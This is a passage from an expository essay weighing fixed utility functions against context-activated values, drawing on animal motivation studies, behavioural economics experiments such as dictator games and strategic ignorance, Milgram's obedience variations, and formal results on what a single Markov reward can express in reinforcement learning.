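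The form of the model that Keramati and Gutkin prefer does not give independent activation. Suppose the animal that lacks 3 units of food also lacks 3 units of water. Its drive is √(81 + 81) ≈ 12.73, the meal lowers it to √(1 + 81) ≈ 9.06, and the reward is only 3.67. Thirst has more than halved the value of the meal, although the animal is just as hungry as before. An additive function of the bodily deficits would give independent activation. For example, with squares in place of fourth powers and no square root, the drive would be a plain sum, and the meal would be worth 8 with or without the thirst.

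They prefer it because needs seem to inhibit one another. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, for instance, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Competition for time could explain part of this, since a hungry animal spends its time looking for food rather than a mate.

In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons while animals responded to cues for food and for water. Overlapping groups of neurons responded to both kinds of cue, but the strength of the response depended on the matching need. Artificially stimulating the neurons that promote hunger increased the responses to food cues but not to water cues. This is some evidence for separate gates in the mechanism, even where the neurons are shared. To choose between the sum and the version with the root, one would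 also need to know whether hunger lowers the response to water cues in a thirsty animal.

Keramati and Gutkin can explain some behaviour that looks like a change of values but comes from foresight. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received an injection of alcohol each day after a distinctive cue, and the drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, the rat's utility function stays the same, but the cue leads the rat to expect a drop in temperature, and warming up is worthwhile because it makes that drop smaller.

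For this to work, the animal must care about when its needs are met. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so it makes no difference how long the animal goes hungry in between. An animal with a drive of 9 that can eat now or one step later gets a total reward of 9 either way. But if each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, eating now is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any such discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

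Two additions were necessary to fit the evidence. Thirsty animals will work for water in the mouth but not for the same water delivered straight to the stomach, although both quench thirst equally well. So in the model, reward depends on how much the drive *should* fall, judging by the taste. Secondly, animals overeat very tasty food, so the model gives such food a bonus T:

reward = D before − D after + T.

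When a single need has a drive of d², adding the bonus T has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the portion size. With T = 4 and K = 2, the animal behaves as if its set point were 1 unit higher. The first addition is a claim about belief that experiments can test separately. The second is closer to a new value, a liking for the taste itself, and it could explain any amount of overeating unless something other than the overeating determines its size.

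Recent work on salt gives some reason to question the smooth curve. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) gave salt solutions to rats that were short of sodium. With the stronger solution, the rats' eagerness faded during the session as their need was met, and both dopamine and behaviour changed abruptly, dopamine slightly earlier. The change in behaviour is compatible with a smooth function, because an animal may stop as soon as the value of another mouthful drops below zero. But if dopamine tracks the value of the salt, its sudden change fits a switch better than a smooth curve.

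The model covers only needs that the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin say it can't yet explain social reward or the attraction of novelty.

### The lever and the flap

The salt-starved rats seemed to know at once what they needed, but thirsty rats often did not in experiments that Dickinson worked on with Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Only rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain.

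A defender of a fixed function can say that the other rats always valued relief from thirst but didn't know that sugar water would provide it. An experiment with more dilute sugar water gives this some support. Thirsty rats preferred the lever without any special experience, perhaps because the liquid tasted like the plain water they had drunk all their lives.

But ignorance can't easily explain what Balleine found in 1992. To eat, his rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap in front of the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. If the full rats valued the food enough to press for it, they should also have collected it, so no single value for "food when full" fits both actions.

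Byrnes explains the difference by suggesting that the innate circuits respond to food the animal expects immediately, while the value of a more remote step, such as pressing the lever, has to be learned from experience. His example is a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine, and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

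One could still treat the lever press as a mistake caused by an outdated estimate of how good the food will be. The utility function then stays fixed, but it no longer describes what motivates the rat at each step. To predict the rat's behaviour, we also need to know which estimates it has updated.

### Cues that make a full animal work

In the experiments so far, a cue could at least give the animal information about the food. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a cue seems to do more. Suppose a rat learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar. Separately, with no levers present, it learns that a tone signals pellets and a buzz signals sugar. The levers then return but deliver nothing, and the experimenter plays the tone. The rat now presses the pellet lever more than the sugar lever.

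A fixed function of food and bodily state doesn't predict this effect. The tone doesn't make the rat hungrier or the pellets tastier, and the rat never learned that the lever works better during the tone. A gate easily explains the effect, since the tone could raise the activation of the interest in pellets without affecting the interest in sugar.

If so, satiety ought to weaken the effect, but the evidence is mixed. In 2007 Laura Corbit, Patricia Janak and Balleine distinguished two forms of the effect in rats. In the general form, a cue for a third food, which neither lever produces, can make a hungry rat press more. This form disappeared when the rats were full. The specific form, in which a cue makes the rat favour the lever that produces the same food, survived. Similarly, Poppy Watson and colleagues found in 2014 that after people working for popcorn and chocolate had eaten their fill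 of one, its cue still made them work for it. But Andreas Eder and David Dignath reported in 2016 that the effect vanished when they made a drink taste unpleasant and people had to consume what they earned.

An effect that persists after satiety is a problem for both sides. Under the fixed function, a full person has no reason to work for more popcorn. But if the cue had activated a *desire* for popcorn, being tired of popcorn should have made some difference. A simpler explanation is that the cue makes the person think of popcorn, which makes them think of the key that produces it. They then press the key without wanting anything, which is similar to Daniel Filan's objection that plans can come to mind out of habit. Eder and Dignath's result suggests that people can overrule this tendency when the outcome is bad enough.

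Another possible explanation is that people take the cue as a hint about which response will be rewarded. Lee Hogarth and colleagues found in 2014 that the effect disappeared when they told people that the cues gave no such information. If people are responding to a supposed hint, a fixed utility function can explain their choices, and only their beliefs were wrong. This explanation is less convincing for rats, which had no chance to learn that the tone was related to the levers.

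An older experiment with salt shows that a cue can influence an action that never produced the relevant outcome. In Byrnes's simplified description, Dickinson and a colleague put rats in a cage with saltwater behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the saltwater door for half of the rats and the plain water door for the other half. The remaining door opened by itself from time to time. The experimenters then made all the rats short of salt and locked the doors. If the rats had followed a fixed utility function, the first group would have pressed more, since only their lever had ever led to salt. Both groups pressed equally often, and they pressed more if they had tasted more salt in that cage. Byrnes thinks that the cage itself aroused the interest in salt, and that the rats pressed the lever because it was the most obvious thing to act on.

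### Snacks for next week

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 office workers in Amsterdam a free snack, to be delivered in a week's time. The choice included fruit and less healthy things such as crisps and chocolate bars. Some people chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The delivery would also come at one of these two times, and people knew which. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack:

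| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If people like crisps more when they are hungry, we would expect the difference between the columns from a fixed function, but not the difference between the rows. Hunger today raised the share by 22 percentage points in one column and 16 in the other, even though it doesn't change how the crisps will taste next week.

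George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin explained this in 2003 as projection bias, a tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In their simplest version, the predicted utility of a snack is a mixture:

predicted utility = (1 − α) · utility in the future state + α · utility in the present state.

If α is 0 the prediction is correct, and if α is 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. Suppose α is 0.5, and crisps are better than an apple by 2 points for a hungry person and worse by 1 point for a full one. Someone who is hungry now and will be full at delivery expects crisps to be better by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and orders them. Someone who is full both now and at delivery correctly expects them to be worse by 1. Read and van Leeuwen's table would imply an α slightly under 0.4, if we assume that the percentages rise in proportion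 to the predicted advantage of the unhealthy snack.

On this reading, people have one fixed utility function and make a mistake about their future state. On the rival reading, hunger activates an interest in rich food, and that interest influences every choice about food, including a choice for next week. People need not have made a wrong prediction. The formula fits both readings because α could measure either an error or the influence of a value that is active now.

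To distinguish a mistake about tastes from an active desire, one could ask people to predict how much they will enjoy each snack and pay them for accuracy. If hungry people predict correctly and still order the crisps, they aren't mistaken about their tastes. Reminding people what they enjoyed before should reduce such mistakes but needn't weaken an active desire. A defender of the fixed function could instead count "crisps ordered while hungry" as a separate outcome, but it is hard to see why anyone would care next week how hungry they were when they ordered.

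Read and van Leeuwen also let people choose again when the snacks arrived. Far more of them now took something unhealthy, as Omar did once he could see the sweets. Projection bias doesn't explain this among people who were equally hungry on both occasions, since they had no change in hunger to mispredict. Having the snack available immediately must have made a difference, whether through temptation, impatience or a value activated by the sight of chocolate.

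## What do giving, obedience and friendship show?

Other people can act as cues too, and Pope and Turner offer three examples in support of shard theory. People will ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but do much less for a distant child in equal danger. They are more willing to plan another meeting with a friend while they are already with that friend. They obey an authority more when the authority is in the room. According to shard theory, the presence of the child, friend or authority activates a value that had less influence before.

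Only the obedience example is based on an experiment. The drowning child comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, and the remark about friends is Turner's observation about himself.

A fixed utility function can explain Turner's observation. Mara may want company equally at all times and still make more plans when she is with her friend, because they can compare diaries and he might be hurt if she didn't suggest anything. We could adapt the snack experiment to test this by asking her in private, sometimes during a visit and sometimes when she has been alone all day, how many evenings she would like to spend with him next month. Next month's evenings are the same either way, so a higher number during visits would suggest that his presence activates her interest in him, unless it only reminds her how much she enjoys his company.

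The two children differ in more than distance. Someone at the pond can see that the child needs help and that nobody else is there to give it, while a distant donor is less sure of both. These doubts may not be the whole explanation. In 2003 Deborah Small and George Loewenstein had people share money with a stranger they knew nothing about. The participants gave more when a draw had already picked the stranger than when the draw was still to come, although the money would do as much good in either case.

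### Milgram's variations

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men for what he described as a study of memory and punishment. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. Milgram varied how close this victim was, with 40 participants in each version:

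| Position of the victim | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In another room, pounding on the wall | 26 |
| In another room, with his voice audible | 25 |
| In the same room | 16 |
| In the same room, with the participant pressing his hand onto a metal plate | 12 |

The experimenter sat a few feet away in all four versions. In another, he left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and 9 of 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 when he stayed.

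The gate explanation is that a closer victim arouses more sympathy, and that the experimenter's presence activates a habit of deference. To keep a fixed utility function, we have to count more things as outcomes, such as how unpleasant it is for the participant to watch a man suffer, and how much harder it is to defy someone face to face than by telephone.

Some of the men who took their orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had demanded but told him they were raising the voltage, which favours the fixed function. If his absence had switched off their deference completely, they would have had no reason to deceive him. They apparently still minded his disapproval, and now they could avoid it without hurting the victim. Deference that was weaker but still active would explain this too. Both accounts also predict Milgram's finding that an experimenter who came back into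 the room could often persuade people to continue after they had refused by telephone.

It is also unclear how many participants thought the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that many did not, because the experimenter stayed calm while a man cried out in pain. In Milgram's later questionnaire, about 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed in the shocks, and another 24 per cent said they had had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata and found that people who said they had fully believed tended to stop earlier than people who had doubted. But participants gave all these answers after the experiment, and anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember having doubts.

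Distance may have changed what people believed. If seeing the victim flinch convinced people that he was in pain, they would have stopped sooner without any change in what they valued. An experimenter who sat calmly in the room may have reassured them that nothing was wrong. Charles Sheridan and Richard King avoided the problem of belief in 1972 by asking 26 students to give real shocks to a puppy, and 20 went to the end. Disbelief therefore can't explain all obedience, but Sheridan and King didn't vary the distance, so we can't tell from their result whether distance works through sympathy or belief.

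### Leaving the game unseen

Experiments with money can keep the outcome more nearly fixed. In the dictator game, a dictator divides a sum with an anonymous receiver who has no say. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students to divide $10 in this way. Then, before the receivers had heard about the game, they offered each dictator $9 to leave instead. If the dictator accepted, the receiver would get nothing and never learn that there had been a game.

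Eleven of the 40 accepted. No utility function over the two people's money can explain this. Someone who cares only about their own money should keep the $10, and someone who also wants the receiver to have money should keep $9 and give away $1.

In a second study, 9 of 21 dictators left the same game. Another 24 played a private version, in which the receiver got any gift as an unexplained extra payment for earlier tasks, and only one of the 24 chose to leave. If people had taken the $9 to escape a hard decision, or because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, they should have left the private game too.

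Dana and colleagues therefore suggest including the receiver's expectations in the dictator's utility:

U = X − m − α·|λ − m|.

Here X is the sum to divide, m is the gift, λ is the gift the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much the dictator minds falling short of it. Suppose the receiver of a share of $10 expects $5. Leaving is worth 9, because a receiver who knows nothing expects nothing. Three dictators with different values of α would then choose as follows:

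| α | Keep everything | Give $5 | Leave with $9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 9 | Keep everything |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 9 | Leave |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | Leave |

The formula explains why both generous and selfish dictators left, but it predicts more departures than occurred. Under the formula, anyone who gives more than $1 only to meet expectations should prefer to leave, yet 26 of the 43 people who had planned a gift in the ordinary game stayed. Dana and colleagues accept that some people care about the receiver's welfare, so the function also needs a term for that.

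Activated sympathy explains the departures less well. The dictators had just decided how much to give a particular person. If that had aroused their sympathy, they should have been reluctant to pay a dollar to leave this person with nothing. A wish to look fair would fit better, and it can be constant. In the private game nothing the dictator does affects how they look to the receiver, so the wish has no influence on the choice, even without a gate that opens only when the receiver will know.

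### Choosing not to know

In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang kept the receiver in the game but hid the consequences instead. One person chose between two options, A and B. In the table, the first amount goes to the person choosing and the second to the receiver.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

When people knew that interests conflicted, 74 per cent chose B. In another version, a coin toss had determined which column applied, and people could click a button for free to find out. Among those whose interests conflicted, only 37 per cent chose B. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with envelopes, so that not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Everyone had to open one of two folders, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding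 out. The share choosing B still fell from 78 to 22 per cent, though only 27 people made choices.

Caring about the receiver's money can't produce this pattern. Let θ be the weight of a dollar for the receiver compared with a dollar for oneself. If interests conflict, B is better when

5 + 5θ > 6 + θ, so θ > 0.25.

Choosing A without looking has an expected utility of 6 + 3θ. For someone who would choose B in a conflict, looking first and then choosing the better option has an expected utility of ½(5 + 5θ) + ½(6 + 5θ) = 5.5 + 5θ. Looking is better whenever θ > 0.25, so everyone who would choose B when informed should look.

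Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, explain the refusal to look with a fixed utility function that includes self-image. They adapt it from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole:

u = a·(θW − c) − kI + μ·E[θ].

Here a is 1 if the person helps and 0 if not, W is the benefit to the other person, and c is the cost of helping. I is 1 if the person looks, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is self-image, where E[θ] is how much the person seems to care about others, judging by what they did and what they knew, and μ is how much this image matters to them. The theorist can't choose E[θ] freely, because it has to equal the average θ of the people who would act the same way. Only completely selfish people knowingly do harm in this model, so being knowingly selfish is worse for one's image than being ignorant.

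To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose helping leaves a person 3 points worse off, even after counting the good it does. Their self-image is worth 4 if they help or learn that no help is necessary, 3 if they don't look, and 0 if they are knowingly selfish. When told of a conflict, they help, because 4 − 3 = 1 is better than 0. But suppose they can choose whether to look, and there is an even chance of a conflict. Looking is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 and not looking is worth 3, so they prefer not to look.

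The model implies that some people would pay to remain ignorant, and that ignorance would lose its attraction once a person had made their choice. Grossman and van der Weele found both. These results count against the simplest explanation with a gate, in which people don't look because nothing has made them think of the receiver, since such people would have no reason to pay. But people who foresee that the other person's $1 will arouse their sympathy might also pay not to see it, as Omar takes a detour to avoid the sweets, and they could safely look once they had chosen.

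Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, used a different control condition to test how much either motive can explain. They kept the game the same but gave the chooser's payment to a third person. With no money of their own at stake, choosers don't need ignorance to avoid looking selfish or to keep sympathy from leading them to give money up. Across six studies with 6,421 participants, people avoided the information more when their own money was at stake. But the effect of image was less than half of what researchers usually infer by subtracting the share of people who are selfish when informed from the share who don't look. Exley and Kessler suggest that much of the remaining ignorance may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or reluctance to choose between two people's interests.

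### The bell ringer at the door

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) studied similar behaviour at a supermarket near Boston. For four days before Christmas in 2009, Trachtman and a paid assistant collected for the Salvation Army at one or both of the main doors, wearing red aprons and ringing a bell. In half of the sessions they said nothing to shoppers, and in the other half they looked at each one and said "please give today".

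Few people avoided a silent bell ringer. A single bell ringer who spoke drew 55 per cent more givers and 69 per cent more in donations than a silent one, but traffic through the ringer's door fell by about a third.

One weakness of the count is that it left out a third door round the corner, which the researchers hadn't realised led into the shop. They infer that the missing shoppers went that way, because traffic through the other main door hardly changed. The study had only 16 blocks of observation, but Andreoni and colleagues found no comparable differences when they counted traffic at the same times of the week in 2013, without bell ringers. A later experiment in Anchorage, Alaska, also found that shoppers avoided a spoken request. They did so most when the temperature was just above freezing, and not at all at 0°F (−18°C), when the walk to the other door was most unpleasant.

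Andreoni and colleagues compare the request to the smell of fresh bread. The request arouses empathy, and people who know this about themselves stay away to limit both their giving and their guilt. They reject explanations based on image, because a shopper can look just as generous by giving to a silent bell ringer, and nobody could have missed the apron and the bell. But they acknowledge that a dislike of refusing requests could also explain the results, if a spoken request creates more pressure than a bell.

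With gates alone, Omar takes a detour only to avoid sweets he would otherwise buy, and shoppers have a reason to avoid the bell ringer only if they expect to give. If refusing is unpleasant in itself, shoppers who would refuse have a reason too. Andreoni and colleagues infer that most of the shoppers who changed doors would not have given. A speaking bell ringer at a single door collected more per minute than any other bell ringer at that door, but should have collected very little if the likely givers had stayed away. Most of the avoidance therefore looks like an attempt to escape the discomfort of saying no. A fixed function can include that discomfort, and gates alone don't explain it.

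The rise in donations is harder to attribute to one motive. People may have given because the request aroused their sympathy or because they didn't want to refuse. An unattended collection box for a similar charity inside the shop could test this. If the request arouses sympathy, shoppers who have just refused a bell ringer who asked them to give should put more in the box than shoppers who have walked past a silent one. If people only dislike refusing, they should not give more.

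An earlier laboratory experiment gives better evidence of a gate. In 2011, Andreoni and Rao had some dictators exchange written messages with receivers, and had others only write the message they would send if they were the receiver. Both groups gave much more than a control group, and the imaginary exchange raised giving as much as the real one. The dictators learned nothing new about the receivers from the imaginary exchange, and it didn't change what the receivers would know. A defender of the fixed function could reply that writing the message changed the dictators' beliefs about what a receiver expects, which is λ in the formula above. To check this, researchers would have to ask dictators to estimate λ with and without the exercise, and see whether giving rises even when the estimate stays the same.

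### How much did image and norms predict in advance?

With enough freedom to choose the image term, one could fit any of these results, but some of them were predicted. Before their second study, Dana and colleagues expected that people would stop leaving once the receiver could learn nothing. Grossman and van der Weele designed their model to explain why people stay ignorant, but it also made predictions about looking afterwards and paying for ignorance.

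Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found a way to measure a norm separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. In work that they published in 2013, people rated how socially appropriate each action in a game was, and earned money if their rating matched the most common one. They therefore had a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion. The utility of an action a is then

u(a) = V(money) + γ·N(a),

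where V is the value of one's own money, N is the measured rating and γ is how much the norm matters. Krupka and Weber compared the usual dictator game with one in which each person starts with $5 and the dictator can take the other's share. The possible final divisions of the money are the same. Raters considered it less appropriate to end up with all $10 by taking it, and dictators in that game left the receivers with more.

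This is a prediction about a new context from a function whose norm term someone else has measured. It also suggests a test for gates, which is whether the same γ fits people's choices in both games. If it does, the context changes only which actions the norm approves of, and a fixed function that includes the norm is enough. If γ has to be larger in one game, the norm itself counts for more there, as we would expect if there were a gate.

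Spiekermann and Weiss, in *Objective and Subjective Compliance*, distinguish people for whom the right action depends on the facts from people for whom it depends on what they believe. The second group can comply with a norm while avoiding inconvenient facts, so they should look for information only when they expect it to reduce what the norm demands.

Other findings fit the theory only with later additions to it. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combines 14 studies of the hidden-payoff game, in which 45 per cent of 3,332 people stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. In one experiment it fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when they would see the information unless they declined it. Over half of the participants in Larson and Capra's experiment stayed ignorant even though they had to choose actively,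 which counts against the explanation that failing to press a button is a better excuse than refusing to look. Putting the two decisions on separate screens reduced ignorance in one study and made almost no difference in another. Small changes in the wording of the question can also have large, unexplained effects.

Context-gating has a mixed record on the same evidence. If sympathy makes people look, cues that arouse empathy should make them look more often, but Grossman and Hua report that such cues had no effect. Pope and Turner's use of Milgram's results doesn't count as a prediction either, since the results had been famous for decades when they proposed shard theory. The theory does rule out deference that has hardly ever been rewarded, such as deference to a stranger holding a balloon, just as it rules out timidity around sunflowers. But a norm term would rule out this deference too,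 because raters are unlikely to consider it inappropriate to refuse the stranger. A better test would use people with unusual histories, such as people whose early experience taught them to distrust doctors but who rate disobeying a doctor as inappropriate as everyone else does. Shard theory predicts that a doctor's presence will influence them less than it influences others, while a norm term with a single γ for everyone predicts no difference.

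## Can one summed reward train an agent to serve several ends?

With rats and people, we have to infer the purpose of a choice from behaviour. But the designer of an artificial agent specifies its reward, so we can ask directly whether a single summed reward is enough to make the agent serve several ends.

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards, with later ones usually counting for less:

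return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The simplest way to give an agent several ends is to write a separate reward for each and add them with fixed weights. The agent then receives only the total.

### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a company. They held that one reward can represent weighted combinations of several objectives, as well as attitudes to risk.

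*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that one reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. It objects that a weighted sum can't express every trade-off, and that an agent which sees only the total adapts badly when the weights change. Suppose a household robot's usual routine earns 3 points for cleaning and 2 for conversation, but the robot has learned only the total of 5. If its owner starts to care twice as much about conversation, the routine is worth 7, but the robot can't work this out from the 5.

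Vamplew and colleagues also argue that, even if the brain has a common currency, its exchange rate with needs such as hunger and thirst changes with context. A changing rate rules out fixed weights on meals and drinks, but a single reward is still possible. In Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, for example, one formula gives the same meal a different reward at each level of hunger.

Silver and colleagues regard methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases, while Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is itself the special case, where the number of rewards is one. But an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing when they conflict. If that rule ranks all lotteries over whole histories as expected utility theory requires, a single function of the history can represent it. Separate rewards are then useful mainly if the designer doesn't yet know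 the rule, if the rule may change, or if rewards given step by step can't express it.

### A balanced day

Suppose an agent can spend a day in three ways:

| | Food | Company | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the market | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| With friends | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Consider an agent that values food and company and can choose among three days. The first day scores 4 for food and 0 for company, the second scores 0 for food and 4 for company, and the third scores 1.5 for each. If the summed reward gives food a weight of w and company a weight of 1 − w, with neither weight negative, the days are worth 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.5. One of the first two is always worth at least 2, so the third never has the highest total, whatever the weights. A rule that ranks days by their lower score would select the third, because its lower score is 1.5 and the other days'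 is 0.

However, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the market and its friends gets 2 of each on average, which is better than the mixed day's 1.5 of each. If only long-run averages matter, the mixed day is a poor choice, and a weighted sum correctly rules it out. The example counts against weights only if every day has to be balanced, for instance because the agent wouldn't survive a day without food.

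Even then, a single reward can work if it isn't a weighted sum. The designer can give the agent a point whenever the smaller of its two running totals goes up by one. An agent that has had 2 units of food and 1 of company today gets a point for the next unit of company and nothing for more food. With no discounting, the day's rewards add up to the smaller total. But the reward depends on what happened earlier in the day, so the agent's state has to include both running totals.

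The coin toss causes a different problem for weights. If food and company count equally, then going to the market every day, seeing friends every day and tossing a coin to choose between them all have the same expected total. An agent trained on that total has no reason to prefer the coin toss. But under the worst-off rule, applied to the averages, the coin toss scores 2 and the other two options score 0.

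### What a reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this last point. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. When a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on several such rewards, a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of those returns. This excludes ranking policies by how well the worst-off end does, unless the same end always does worst. Apart from trivial cases, it also excludes giving one end strict priority over another, counting how many ends reach a threshold, and maximising one end while keeping another above a minimum.

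The theorem requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate justify this requirement by pointing out that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones it does find. A reward that only has to make one particular policy best is nearly always possible. We could give the agent a point whenever it does what that policy prescribes, much as we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent does.

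Risk aversion is also a problem, despite what Silver and colleagues wrote. Suppose we prefer a reliable return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. In expected utility theory, we would apply a curved function to the return, so that 11 counts for less than twice as much as 5. Skalse and Abate show that no second Markov reward can produce such a curve for every possible sequence of states and actions, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. Any Markov reward that ranks all the sequences in the same order only changes the zero and the unit of the return. This is because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward can't reflect unless the state records it.

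Trouble can arise even with a single task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of an agent that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when its state consists only of its position. Another of their examples has the same structure as Fishburn's dinners. Suppose an agent chooses fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and either order is fine as long as it doesn't eat the same thing twice. If its state records only which meal it is, the value of a day is a number for lunch plus a number for dinner. So

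(fish, meat) + (meat, fish) = (fish, fish) + (meat, meat),

because the same four numbers appear on both sides. The two varied days therefore can't both be better than the two monotonous ones. But if the state at dinner includes what the agent had for lunch, a reward of 1 for a different dinner is enough.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. They also found an efficient method for constructing a suitable reward when one exists.

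Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. In a known environment, a designer can list the places with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. That list is useless in an unfamiliar building, although the instruction still makes sense. Knowing the instruction is therefore better for predicting what an agent will do somewhere new than knowing the reward that reproduced it in the old environment.

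Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. Four of their five axioms are the usual ones for expected utility. The fifth concerns a step t that comes before either of two futures, A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Here γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have the form

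u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

A step can therefore reduce the importance of everything that follows, but it can't reverse a preference between two futures. Eating fish for lunch reverses the preference between fish and meat at dinner, so it violates the axiom. A step also can't change the weight of food without changing the weight of company, because γ(t) multiplies the whole future. For a smell to double the agent's interest in food and nothing else, the agent has to observe the smell, or some trace of it, when it eats. The reward for eating can then depend on the smell, which is another case of absorbing the context.

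Without the fifth axiom, we can still reward the agent at each step by the amount that step changes the utility of its whole history. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this generally requires a complete memory, which the agent and an observer may both lack. Even a modest amount of memory adds many states. If food and company each have ten possible running totals, recording both multiplies the number of states by a hundred.

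No amount of memory helps with some other goals. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety margin from falling below zero. It has three ways to drive:

| | Earnings | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

A is better than B, because B is too dangerous. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin each morning and drives in style C on heads. If it drives in style A on tails, it averages 0.5 for earnings and 0.5 for safety. If it drives in style B on tails, it averages 1.5 for earnings and 0 for safety, which is acceptable and earns more. Mixing both options with C therefore reverses the preference between them, which violates expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such constrained goals don't always count as goals under their definition. One could equally conclude that their definition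 is too narrow, since it is ordinary to want a limit on the average rate of accidents.

A single reward also can't represent incomplete preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function can encode only goals that are comparable and commensurable, so it can't encode the preferences of the would-be emigrant who can't rank freedom against security. Still, none of these results shows that an agent with several ends always needs several rewards. Many of the failures disappear once the state records enough information, and the remaining disagreement is over whether the usual axioms are reasonable.

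### Why separate learners may wait for ever

A designer can give each end its own learner and add up their predicted returns instead of adding up the rewards. For a fixed policy, the result is the same. Suppose food is to the agent's left and a friend is to its right. Reaching either is worth 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also wait for a step, which multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.9. If its policy is to wait once and then go left, the food learner predicts 0.9 and the company learner predicts 0, which add up to the correct return of 0.9.

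But suppose each learner estimates the best it could do if it made all the later decisions itself:

| | Go left | Go right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Company learner | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

Waiting has the highest sum, so the agent waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it waits again, and it never gets anything. The food learner's value for waiting is based on the agent going left next, and the company learner's is based on it going right, but the agent can't do both.

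*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of trap. With two rewards that each end the episode, the agent waits whenever γ times their sum is greater than the larger reward. If the rewards are equal, it waits for any γ above 0.5.

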